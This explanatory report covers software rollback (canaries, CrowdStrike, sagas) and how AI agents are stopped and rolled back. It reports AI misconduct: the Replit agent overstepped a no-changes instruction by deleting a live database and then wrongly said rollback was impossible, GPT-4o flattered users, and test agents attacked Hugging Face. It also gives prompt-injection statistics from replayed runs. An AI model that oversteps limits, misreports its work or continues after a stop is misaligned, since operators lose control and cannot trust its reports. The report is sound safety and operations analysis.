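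### A release that operators can reverse

Airlines could reinstall L103+ because Airbus had kept it, given it part numbers and recorded which aircraft could use it. Online services do the same thing far more often. In versioned redeployment, engineers release each change as an identified version, so that they can release any earlier version again. A careful release goes through six steps:

1. Engineers turn the program's source code into a build, a finished package that nobody may change afterwards. They give it a version number and a fingerprint calculated from its contents.
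2. They record the configuration (the settings the program reads) and the data format that the build expects.
3. They make a canary release, which gives the new version to a small share of machines or users first.
4. An automatic health check compares the canary with machines that still run the old version.
5. If the canary does well, the new version spreads in stages, with another check at each stage.
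6. If any check fails, the release system reinstalls the last good version and alerts the engineers.

Engineers keep the finished build because the same source code can produce a different program a year later if the compiler or a library has changed. They can also use the build's fingerprint to confirm what each machine is running. At Knight Capital, comparing fingerprints across servers would have identified the one the technician missed.

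The check in step 4 compares machines running at the same time because error rates vary with traffic. If engineers compared Friday's canary with Thursday's figures, they could mistake a busy evening for a fault.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes an automatic rollback system. Each team decides beforehand which measurements count as success, how quickly its release should spread and what happens if it fails. A new version first handles traffic from Cloudflare's employees, then from a growing share of customers, starting with those who pay nothing. If a step fails, the system starts the rollback without waiting for a person.

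A canary reduces the harm done per minute, and automatic rollback removes most of the time spent deciding whether to roll back. Suppose a fault in a new version makes one request in 1,000 fail on a service that receives a million requests a minute. If the new version runs everywhere for five minutes, 5,000 requests fail, compared with 50 if it runs only on a canary that receives 1% of requests.

### What a canary can catch

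That canary handles 10,000 requests a minute. How long engineers have to watch it depends on how rare the fault is:

| The fault affects one request in | Failures per minute in the canary | Wait for a 95% chance of seeing one | Failures per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 18 seconds | 1.44 million |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 30 minutes | 14,400 |
| 10 million | 0.001 | 50 hours | 144 |

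The failure in the last row could easily be a race condition. It appears in the canary about once every 1,000 minutes, or 17 hours, so a canary that runs for one hour has a 94% chance of missing it. After the full release, it occurs every ten minutes.

Some races are even harder to catch with a canary. Suppose a fault occurs only when two requests collide and the new version is handling both. In a 1% canary, each request has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the new version, so both reach it in only about 1 in 10,000 collisions. A race that would occur every ten minutes after full release would then appear in the canary about once every 69 days.

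The table also assumes that every failure is recognisable as new. If one request in 1,000 already fails for ordinary reasons, the canary has ten errors a minute before the new fault adds any. A fault in one request in 100,000 adds one error every ten minutes, which is easily lost in the normal variation. Over t minutes, the new fault adds 0.1t errors, while chance typically moves the count of ordinary errors up or down by √(10t). For the extra errors to reach three times that variation,

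0.1t = 3 × √(10t)

which gives t = 9,000 minutes, or more than six days. Engineers can shorten this by sorting errors by type, because an error message that the old version never produced stands out immediately.

A larger canary finds rare faults sooner. If it receives 10% of requests, the 50 hours in the table fall to five, but a common fault reaches ten times as many people. Operators usually compromise by starting with a very small canary and enlarging it in stages.

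Sending more traffic to the canary doesn't help if the conditions that cause the fault never occur there. Releasing first to non-paying customers can't reveal a fault in a feature that only paying customers use. A program that slowly fills its memory may run well for three days and fail on the fourth. And if the new version charges customers the wrong amount but reports each payment as successful, counting errors won't reveal the problem.

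### Configuration and Snapstone

Changing a setting can alter a program as much as changing its code. A program with 20 on-off settings has about a million (2²⁰) possible combinations, and engineers will have tested only a few of them. Changing one setting can put every machine running the program into an untested combination at once.

Until its two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare released code in stages but sent new settings everywhere within seconds. That speed helps customers who need to block an attack, but Cloudflare concluded that its own changes rarely needed it.

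Cloudflare responded with a new system called Snapstone, which it described in 2026. A team first chooses a unit of configuration, such as a data file like the one that caused the November outage or a single control flag like the one involved in December. Snapstone then packages each change to that unit as a release, spreads it gradually while monitoring the servers' health, and restores the earlier setting if the servers do badly. Teams could do this before Snapstone, but each had to do much of the work itself, and many settings were changed without these safeguards.

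Cloudflare says that if November's faulty file went out today, it would affect no more than a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible because servers failed as soon as they read the file, and a canary works best on faults that appear immediately. Snapstone would help much less with a race as rare as the one in Amazon's DNS automation. It also protects only the settings that someone has added to it.

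Cloudflare has gone further with the system that runs customers' programs on its servers, and now runs separate copies of it for different groups of customers. Each new version reaches the free customers' copy first. In one week of 2026, the company started more than 50 releases of this system, and several were often rolling out at the same time.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike had the same gap between code and configuration. Its security program, called a sensor, runs in the kernel, the innermost part of the Windows operating system, where a serious error stops the whole computer. CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor's code in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent the rules for recognising attacks in separate files to every customer at once, including those who had chosen to stay behind.

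CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, published in August 2024, explains what went wrong. One type of rule was meant to examine 21 values, but the sensor supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every rule of that type accepted anything as the 21st value, so the sensor never tried to read it. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that did examine the 21st value. Sensors tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. The program that checked new rules missed the error because it was also written to expect 21 values from the sensor.

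CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected computers that had not yet received the file, but did little for those that had already crashed. When they restarted, they loaded the sensor and the faulty file early on and crashed again, often before they could download the corrected file. Whether a computer recovered by itself depended on a race between the download and the crash, and some did recover after repeated restarts.

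For the rest, someone had to start Windows in a restricted mode, delete the file and restart the computer. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, usually a different one for each computer. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total. If a technician had spent 15 minutes on each, the repairs would have taken over two million hours. By 29 July, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again.

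Airbus's recall also required technicians to visit thousands of machines. But the aircraft were on the ground, the technicians' equipment did not depend on the suspect software, and airlines could plan the work. CrowdStrike's rollback relied on the computers the update had disabled.

A canary release would have caught this fault almost at once. A first stage of 1% would have reduced the number of affected computers from 8.5 million to about 85,000, but those would still have needed repair by hand. To avoid manual repair, a device must be able to roll itself back. Many phones keep two copies of their operating system and return to the older one if the new one repeatedly fails to start. Similarly, the sensor could have counted failed starts and returned to its previous rules after the second. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for its rules, let customers choose when to receive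 them, and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading it.

### Code, data and effects in the world

EASA's directive did not require airlines to convert any stored data when they reinstalled the earlier L103+ software. A payment system is harder to roll back, because its operator has to deal separately with the code, the stored data and the money that has already moved.

Suppose a shop takes 200 orders a minute, at $50 each. At 9:00 it releases a new payment program that charges one customer in 100 twice. By 9:30, when the operator notices, the shop has taken 6,000 orders and made 60 extra charges, worth $3,000.

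Reinstalling the old program takes a few minutes and prevents more double charges. The 60 customers are still $50 short.

The operator could then restore the shop's data from a checkpoint (a saved copy of its state) taken at 9:00. This would delete the 60 extra charges from the shop's records, along with all 6,000 genuine orders. The bank would still have taken $303,000 from customers. Some of them, finding no trace of their order, would probably order and pay again.

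An operator can recover the missing half-hour from a transaction log. Most databases record each change in a log before writing it to the stored data. After a crash, the database loads its latest checkpoint and repeats the completed changes from the log. An operator can also stop the replay at a chosen moment, such as just before someone mistakenly deleted a table at 9:12. But this log contains the 60 extra charges as well as the genuine ones, so a full replay would bring the extra charges back. The operator would do better to leave the data in place and correct the wrong entries one by one.

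Restoring data is harder still when several programs keep separate checkpoints. If the shop's order system goes back to 9:00 and its delivery system goes back to 9:10, the delivery system will list parcels for orders that the order system no longer has. The delivery system then has to go back further. If that undoes a message it sent to the warehouse, as it may, the warehouse system must go back too. Elnozahy and colleagues' survey of rollback methods calls this the domino effect. Designers can prevent it by having all the programs save matching checkpoints.

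None of this returns the $3,000. To return it, the shop needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the effect of an earlier one that cannot be erased. In this case, the shop must refund each of the 60 customers. A refund does not restore the earlier state exactly, because the customer's statement still shows the second charge and the refund, and the bank may have added a fee if that charge overdrew the account.

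Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem built compensating actions into database design in their 1987 paper *Sagas*. They were concerned with long transactions, which can hold locks for hours and keep everyone else waiting. They proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, and writing a compensating transaction in advance for each. The sale of a concert ticket could look like this:

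| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reserve the seat | release the seat |
| 2 | charge the card $60 | refund $60 |
| 3 | issue the ticket | cancel the ticket |

If the system cannot issue the ticket, it works backwards, refunding the $60 and then releasing the seat. Every saga therefore ends with either all its steps completed or each completed step compensated for.

However, other people can act on the intermediate states before they are undone. While the seat was reserved, another customer may have seen that the concert was sold out and gone elsewhere, and releasing the seat doesn't bring that customer back.

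Compensating actions can also go wrong. If the system requests a refund from the bank and gets no response, it cannot determine whether the bank has paid. If it repeats the request, the customer might be refunded twice. The usual solution is to give each refund its own identifier, so that the bank can recognise and ignore repeated requests.

Some actions have no adequate compensation. Elnozahy and colleagues give the example of a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has dispensed. Before dispensing cash, the machine should save enough information to restore its record of the withdrawal after a crash. More generally, designers should put the action that is hardest to reverse last, after every step that might fail.

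### How rollback fails

Old code may be unable to read new data. Suppose the old payment program stores $50 as 50, and the new one stores it in cents, as 5,000. If the operator reinstalls the old program, it will read the new records as $5,000. Engineers can avoid this by making the change over several releases:

| Version | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dollars | dollars |
| 2 | both | dollars |
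| 3 | both | cents |
| 4 | cents | cents |

Each record needs a label giving its unit. An operator can then roll back from version 3 to version 2 at any time, but not to version 1. Before releasing version 4, engineers have to convert the remaining old records.

A similar problem occurs during the rollback. Unless the operator stops the service, some machines run the old version while others run the new one, and they exchange messages and write to the same database. Testing each version separately would not cover this mixture. Work intended for the new version can also keep arriving after the old one is restored, as it did when Knight Capital removed its new code.

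Rollback can also restore a known vulnerability. A release often contains several changes, so an operator who withdraws it because of a faulty menu may also withdraw a security repair. By then, attackers may have worked out from the repair what it fixed. Some devices block the installation of older software for this reason, so their makers have to send the old code out again as a new version, with the security repair added. Smaller releases reduce the problem because withdrawing one undoes fewer other changes.

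A checkpoint may already contain the fault. If a race condition corrupts an account balance without raising an error, every later copy will include the wrong balance. An operator who makes a copy each night and keeps the latest 14 has no clean copy left if nobody notices for 20 days. FirstEnergy's backup server inherited corrupted data in a similar way in 2003. Operators can catch some of this damage by testing each copy against rules that should always hold, such as that the balances add up to the bank's total.

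Rollback does not help if the release did not cause the fault. Engineers usually suspect the most recent change, but when releases are frequent, an unrelated fault will often follow one by chance. A system with 50 releases a week has one about every 3.4 hours, so there is about a 26% chance that a release began in the hour before a fault that occurs at a random moment. A large company has many such systems, which makes a recent release somewhere even more likely. The cause may instead be an expired security certificate, a broken cable or a sudden rise in traffic. Even when the release is the cause, reversing it may not be enough if it has set off a metastable failure.

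Finally, the operator has to be able to reach the controls. In both of Cloudflare's outages, security systems kept employees from tools they needed, and some internal systems were down because they depended on Cloudflare's own network. In November, many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had failed. Cloudflare has since set up backup ways to authorise access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using them on 7 April 2026.

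### When to fix forward

The alternative to rollback is a forward fix, a new version that corrects the fault. It's the better choice if the old version can't read the current data or has a serious vulnerability, and the only choice if there is no earlier version without the fault, as with Amazon's DNS automation in October 2025.

In most other cases, rolling back first is safer. The old version has already run in production, while a forward fix is new code that engineers often write in a hurry. Even a carefully reviewed fix can fail, as one Amazon team learned from its model checker. Rollback also lets engineers look for the cause while the service runs on the old version. The eventual fix should go through the same canary and health checks as any other release, or through a faster path they have already tested.

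Similarly, Garcia-Molina and Salem allowed a system with a partly finished saga to work backwards through the compensating actions or to continue forward from a saved point. If a customer has paid for a ticket and only the e-mail has failed, sending the e-mail again is simpler than refunding the money and releasing the seat. If the concert has been cancelled, retrying will not help.

The A320 recall may eventually combine both methods. EASA's 2026 directive still bans L104 on the affected aircraft but accepts L103+ and approved later computers. Daniels assumes a future version will restore the protection against loss of control without the weakness.

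## Can AI agents be stopped and rolled back in the same way?

In 2025, airlines reinstalled earlier software on their A320s. It came as one numbered package, and they had no stored data to convert. An AI agent, however, collects notes, permissions and unfinished work while it runs. An operator can stop the agent and reinstall an earlier version, as with any other program, but this doesn't remove that stored information, which determines much of what the agent does next, or undo what the agent has already done.

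An AI agent is a model joined to software, called a harness, that lets it use tools. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, the harness connects the model to files, accounts and other programs, and determines which actions the agent can take. To pay a $900 invoice, for example, the model writes a payment request. The harness sends the request to the bank and passes the bank's reply to the model, which then writes its next request. Stopping the harness halts this control loop.

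### What an agent's state includes

| Part of the state | Example in an agent that pays invoices | How an operator returns to an earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| model version | the model released in June | select the older model, if its maker still offers it |
| instructions | "ask before paying more than $5,000" | reinstall the earlier text |
| memory | notes of suppliers' bank accounts | restore a saved copy or correct single notes |
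| permissions | a key to the company's bank account | revoke the key or issue a narrower one |
| calls in progress | a payment that the bank has not yet confirmed | no earlier version exists |
| agents it has started | assistants that each handle some of the invoices | no earlier version exists |

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, describes an agent's configuration as its model, prompts, memory, tools, governance limits and orchestration (the logic that determines what runs when). Operators can keep versions of all of these, but Lonkar warns that restoring them cannot reverse what the agent has already done outside its own system. Restoring them also doesn't deal with a payment in progress or a running assistant, so the operator has to find and handle each one separately.

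*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines state more broadly, as any information that remains available after the event that produced it and can affect later decisions. This includes a file that several agents share.

Many companies change an agent's instructions with less care than its code. AWS's customer guide *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends giving version numbers to instructions, tool permissions and decision limits, and trying each new version on 5–10% of traffic. Operators should also choose a known-good version as a baseline and be able to return to it within five minutes. The baseline can be older than the previous version, which may be only an hour old and unproven. AWS recommends practising the rollback every quarter.

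### Withdrawing a model: GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT. The company had finished releasing the update on 25 April. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash.

OpenAI says it had decided by Sunday 27 April that this was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

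OpenAI had first tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. This was predictable, because flattery tends to raise approval. A canary release can't catch a fault that improves the score its operators are watching. Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the measurements.

The rollback replaced the model for everyone, but it could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. Rolling back an agent's model also leaves its memory in place, so the older model can still read whatever the withdrawn model wrote there.

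### Two agents and one file

Suppose two agents maintain a page of information for a shop's customers. Agent A saves a copy of the page before each edit so it can undo its mistakes.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Delivery time on the page | Phone number on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | saves a copy | | 3 days | old |
| 9:01 | writes "30 days" by mistake | | 30 days | old |
| 9:05 | | corrects the phone number | 30 days | new |
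| 9:10 | restores its saved copy | | 3 days | old |

The undo corrected the delivery time but also erased Agent B's work. This is the lost update again, over ten minutes instead of a few nanoseconds. If Agent A had noticed its mistake at 9:04, its undo would have done no harm. A test that compares the page with its 9:00 version would miss the loss, because the two versions match.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file. The simplest restores the copy saved before the edit, even if the file has changed since. A more cautious method restores that copy only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to identify the agent's changes, then reverses only those.

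| Change since the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | recovers the original | recovers the original | recovers the original |
| in another paragraph | erases the later work | leaves the file for a person | removes only the agent's edit |
| on the same line | erases the later work | leaves the file for a person | leaves the file for a person |

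Each result held for all four of their test files. When no saved copy was available, the system withheld the edit.

Waghmare and Sufi found a similar problem with Git, a program that records versions of a project's files. If a colleague had recorded a version after the agent's, the usual command to undo the latest version removed the colleague's version from the project's current history and left the agent's in place.

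They made all these changes one at a time, so they did not test what happens if someone edits the file during the undo. A program that checks whether the file is unchanged and then restores the old copy could have its own check-then-act race.

### Following a stop through a payment task

Suppose a company's agent has 400 invoices to pay. It starts four assistant agents and gives each 100 invoices. Each pays two a minute, so after ten minutes they have paid 80. The operator then notices that one supplier's money is going to the wrong account, because the main agent's memory contains a wrong account number. The operator presses the stop button in the main agent's window.

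| Part of the task | If the operator stops only the main agent | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| the main agent | halts | make sure that nothing restarts it |
| the four assistants | pay the other 320 invoices in 40 minutes | end each one |
| payments the bank has accepted | go ahead | ask the bank which it can still cancel |
| a payment dated Friday | leaves on Friday | cancel it at the bank |
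| a rule to pay small invoices on arrival | starts the agent again at the next invoice | switch the rule off |
| the key to the bank account | still works | revoke it |
| the wrong account number | stays in memory for the next run | correct it and every copy |

(The assistants carry on because they run as separate processes. Some harnesses end an agent's assistants along with it, and an operator needs to know which kind the company has.)

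*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about defence in Eurasia Review, describes a similar hypothetical case. An operator suspends an agent's authority to redirect military shipments, and the main screen confirms the suspension. But a second agent, working for the first through another service, keeps redirecting shipments until it is too late to cancel them safely.

The quickest way to stop all four payment assistants is probably to revoke the bank key. But if the operator needs the same key to cancel payments, revoking it blocks the cancellations too. The company should keep a separate login for cancelling payments.

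Emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers that run their models, as well as end the agents' own processes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave this advice in August 2026, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*. A company can take these steps for its own agents, but it can't stop other copies of the same model that its supplier runs for other customers.

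Before restarting the task, the operator should get a list of payments from the bank and compare it with the invoices. The agents' own records are not enough, because an agent may have halted after sending a payment but before recording it. Restarting from its records would then pay that supplier twice.

PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* points out that security software may not notice when an agent pays a vendor twice, because the agent is using a valid login. The article also reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Only 11% said they automatically blocked an agent that went outside its job, while 38% waited for a person to approve the action and 24% only logged it.

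### The stand-down drill

In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire published a proposal for testing whether AI agents can be stopped before the need arises. In a stand-down drill, an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have ceased all activity and can no longer reach its systems. The proposal would require agents to pass the drill before getting access to an organisation's systems.

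The check on access matters because it can stop an agent however the model responds. The harness can block every further request, or the bank can reject the key. An order to stop that is only a message to the model works only if the model responds properly.

The organisation has to run the drill while its agents work together. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cyber-security tests, agents that were meant to work in isolation reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI described the agents as research systems with reduced safeguards, but testing any one of them alone could not have revealed what they did as a group.

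Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, suggests a more detailed drill for network operators:

1. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, including a message to a supplier that waits to go out and an account update in a queue.
2. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission.
3. Someone then checks, without relying on the agent's dashboard, whether the waiting actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the assistants' tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

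He also wants an agent's permission to expire at the end of each maintenance period, and he wants the same limits to apply to any assistant the agent starts.

These are sensible proposals, but an organisation would need many drills to learn much about rare failures. By the 3/t rule, 30 drills without a failure support only the claim that fewer than about one stop in ten will fail. A drill with two agents and one queue is also weak evidence about a team of 50 agents that can start more agents.

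### Five classes of reversibility

Some actions need more caution because stopping the agent afterwards can't undo them. Waghmare and Sufi of Two Much Labs sort an agent's actions into five classes before the agent takes them.

| Class | Meaning | An example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing outside the agent changes | reading an invoice | act |
| R1, restorable | the agent can put back exactly what was there | editing a private file after saving a copy | act, then tell someone |
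| R2, compensable | a further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | booking a courier who charges $5 for cancelling | ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | removing a colleague's access to the accounts | ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | e-mailing customers' private details to a stranger | never act without a person's authorisation |

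An action belongs in R1 only if the system has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed version. If an action has several effects, the worst one determines its class. Saving a confidential report in a public folder is therefore R4, even though anyone with access could delete the file a minute later. Any action the system does not recognise is also R4.

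The classes measure whether someone can undo an action, not how much harm the action does. If an agent cancels a hospital's order for medicine, the hospital may be able to reorder for a small fee, but patients could suffer in the meantime.

With help from AI, Waghmare and Sufi drafted a classification of 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. They classed 333 as changing nothing (R0) and 115 as irreversible (R4). Those 115 are more than half of the 203 tools that change something.

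They compared these labels with hints that toolmakers already provide under the standard, such as "read-only" or "destructive". They could convert the hints into classes for 481 tools, and these classes differed from the labels for 118 of them. The hints gave a stricter class for 85 tools and a more lenient one for 33. No hint can mark an action as compensable, so all 13 R2 tools in the comparison got a different class from the hints. For 61 tools, whether the agent had to ask a person first would depend on whether it used the labels or the hints.

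The comparison can't show which system is right. Sufi reviewed 150 of the labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, and rated 148 of them. His rating matched the draft for 75 and was stricter for 67. The disagreement was greatest for R1, where he kept only one of the 31 labels, which is worrying because an agent may make R1 changes without asking. Part of the difference came from unsettled questions, such as whether to assume that an outsider has seen a change, so two careful companies could label the same tool differently.

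### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also worked out when their system would have paused to ask for approval in 2,158 recorded agent runs from two existing test collections. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted malicious instructions in the material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of those runs, and the researchers could connect 29 of the successes to a particular action.

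A simple rule, "ask before every change", would have paused 18 of those 29 actions, while their system would have paused all of them. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule.

All 11 of the additional actions were visits to websites. The system treats such a visit as a possible disclosure if the agent has already read data, because a request to an outside site can carry information. Treating web visits as ordinary reading brought the count back down to 18, so the improvement comes from how the system classifies web visits.

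Both rules would interrupt people often. Of the 770 ordinary runs that agents had completed successfully, only 119 (about 15%) would have finished without a request for approval under the new system. The study didn't rerun the agents, so it can't show what they would have done after a refusal, or whether tired employees would approve everything. All the runs used one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed.

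### Trying the undo

The recovery experiments are more persuasive because they compared labels with what happened. Besides the file edits, Waghmare and Sufi tried six tools for Git and for databases in 16 situations, with two sets of data for each. Many undo actions worked in the simple case. Recording a new version in Git was labeled R1, and its standard undo restored everything they measured, except when the project was in the middle of merging two lines of work. In that case, the undo lost the markers of the unfinished merge.

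In one database test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database exactly to its earlier state but also destroyed the row. A program that checked for later additions did not delete the table.

When a tester closed a browser tab and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor. The text survived in all three if the page had saved every keystroke on the computer. The test set-ups differed, so the browsers themselves may not explain all of these results. No single class fits "close the tab", and an operator has to test the actual page and browser before calling it restorable.

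Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often recovery works in general. But one counterexample is enough to show that an unconditional recovery label is wrong, and they found several using ordinary software.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it ran commands that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

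When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent's answer was that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked.

The agent's wrong answer was perhaps more dangerous than the deletion. If Lemkin had accepted it, he might have spent weeks rebuilding the records by hand, or entered new data in the empty database, which a later restoration would have overwritten. A model can make a confident statement about backups without checking whether any exist. Operators should therefore check the backup system itself, preferably by testing a restoration before anything goes wrong.

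The ban on changes was similarly weak because it was an instruction to the model, and the harness still had permission to alter the live database. Removing that permission would have enforced the ban whatever the model did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, so that an agent could experiment without touching real records.

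In the terms of *Can You Undo It?*, the same command to delete a database is irreversible if there is no backup, but may be restorable if the agent's operator can reach a recent one.

### Memories and their copies

Most research on agents with memory is about making them remember. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on what they stored earlier. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. Only 66 dealt with forgetting, and 27 (about 6%) offered any kind of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the memory was corrupted, or what resources it required.

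The survey doesn't cover the whole field, and it includes only published work, so companies may have better tools that they haven't described. However, Ding and colleagues searched especially hard for work on rollback, deletion and permissions, so the true share may well be lower. Their figure of 27 also combines methods for restoring a stored fact, for unwinding a half-finished task and, more rarely, for offsetting an effect in the outside world.

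Correcting a memory is difficult because agents copy it. Suppose the payment agent stored the wrong account number on Monday. By Friday, the number could also be in a summary of the week, a saved procedure for paying that supplier, the index the agent searches, and the memory of another agent that read the summary. If the operator corrects only Monday's note, any of the other four copies can still cause the next payment to go to the wrong account.

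Ding and colleagues describe a system that records which notes each summary or procedure came from. When someone withdraws a note, the system also withdraws everything derived from it, and restores a derived item only after checking it against the remaining sources. This requires a complete record. If a program condenses 50 notes into a paragraph without listing them, the operator has to discard the whole paragraph or risk keeping an error from a withdrawn note.

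If no other agent has the wrong number, restoring the whole memory from Sunday's copy would remove it without any tracing. But the restore would also delete every correct note made since Sunday.

Chen and colleagues point out that causing harm is easier than repairing it, because one surviving copy of an error is enough to cause harm, while a repair has to reach every copy. Their review drew on 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing derived copies. They recommend that testers let the agent resume its work after the repair and watch whether the error returns. If a test ends when the agent stops, testers can't tell whether the agent's memory was corrected or only a payment was halted.

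Restoring an agent's memory can even cause duplicate payments. Suppose the agent pays invoice 118, the computer crashes, and the operator restores the agent's state from before the payment. The restored state lists invoice 118 as unpaid, so the agent pays it again. Banks can recognise a repeated request by its identifier, as described earlier for refunds. But a language model seldom writes the same request twice, so if the harness calculates the identifier from the wording, the bank will usually treat the second request as new.

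The harness can avoid this by calculating the identifier from the invoice number. A more general remedy, which Ding and colleagues attribute to Zheng and colleagues, is to record every irreversible action and its result. When the restored agent tries to repeat a recorded action, the harness gives it the recorded result and sends nothing to the bank. The operator has to keep this record, and a list of approvals the agent has already used, outside the state that a rollback restores. Otherwise, a manager's permission for a single payment of $900 becomes valid again each time someone restores the agent.

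## Who should trigger the stop: the operator, the machine or the state?

Cloudflare's kill switch broke customers' websites for roughly 25 minutes in December 2025, and 21 of those minutes passed between the declaration of an incident and the reversal. However fast a stop is, someone or something must first decide to use it. The operator's staff can make that decision, or a program that doesn't wait for them, or a government, as some American lawmakers proposed in 2026.

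### Why people stop late

Alarms can arrive faster than anyone can read them. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, considers an average of about one alarm every ten minutes manageable.

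People also learn to ignore alarms that are often false. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, students worked on another task while alarms sounded, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were real. When only a quarter were real, these students ignored about three-quarters of the alarms, including real ones they could not tell from false ones.

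In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to handle whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator must watch a system that almost never fails and take over when it does. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, and she asked who would notice when the alarms stopped working. When the alarms failed in Ohio 20 years later, nobody noticed for more than an hour.

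Taking over is also hard for someone who has only been watching. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over an automated plant when an alarm sounds doesn't have that time. Skills also fade without use, so she concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

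A later study supports part of this. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Operators may therefore need practice at recognising when to stop a system more than practice at pressing the stop button.

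Some people see the danger and still hesitate, because a needless stop is expensive or because they doubt that the decision is theirs. A fire on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people in July 1988. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, kept pumping oil into the connected pipelines after the fire began, helping to feed it. Claymore's manager did not have permission from the company's control centre to shut down, and production would have taken days to restart. A manager in that position expects blame for a needless stop but may escape blame for a late one if no harm follows.

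### How quickly people take back control

The best measurements of how long people take to resume control come from driving simulators. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people ride in a simulated self-driving car at 70 miles per hour and occasionally asked them to take over when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when they were reading. At that speed, a car travels about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and about 800 metres in 26. If a designer allows only the median time, half of the drivers will not have taken control by the end of it.

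An operator who responds quickly may still respond badly. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) warned drivers to take over either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those given five seconds reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers' steering took about 35 to 40 seconds to become steady again after they took over.

All these drivers knew they were in an experiment, and they could see most of what they needed to know from the road ahead. An engineer paged at night has to log in and find out which of several hundred alarms matters, so it is more realistic to allow minutes than seconds to respond.

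Practice seems to help people take over from automation. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers doing so and found that they responded faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment. This supports drills to some extent, although the task was simple and was repeated after a short interval.

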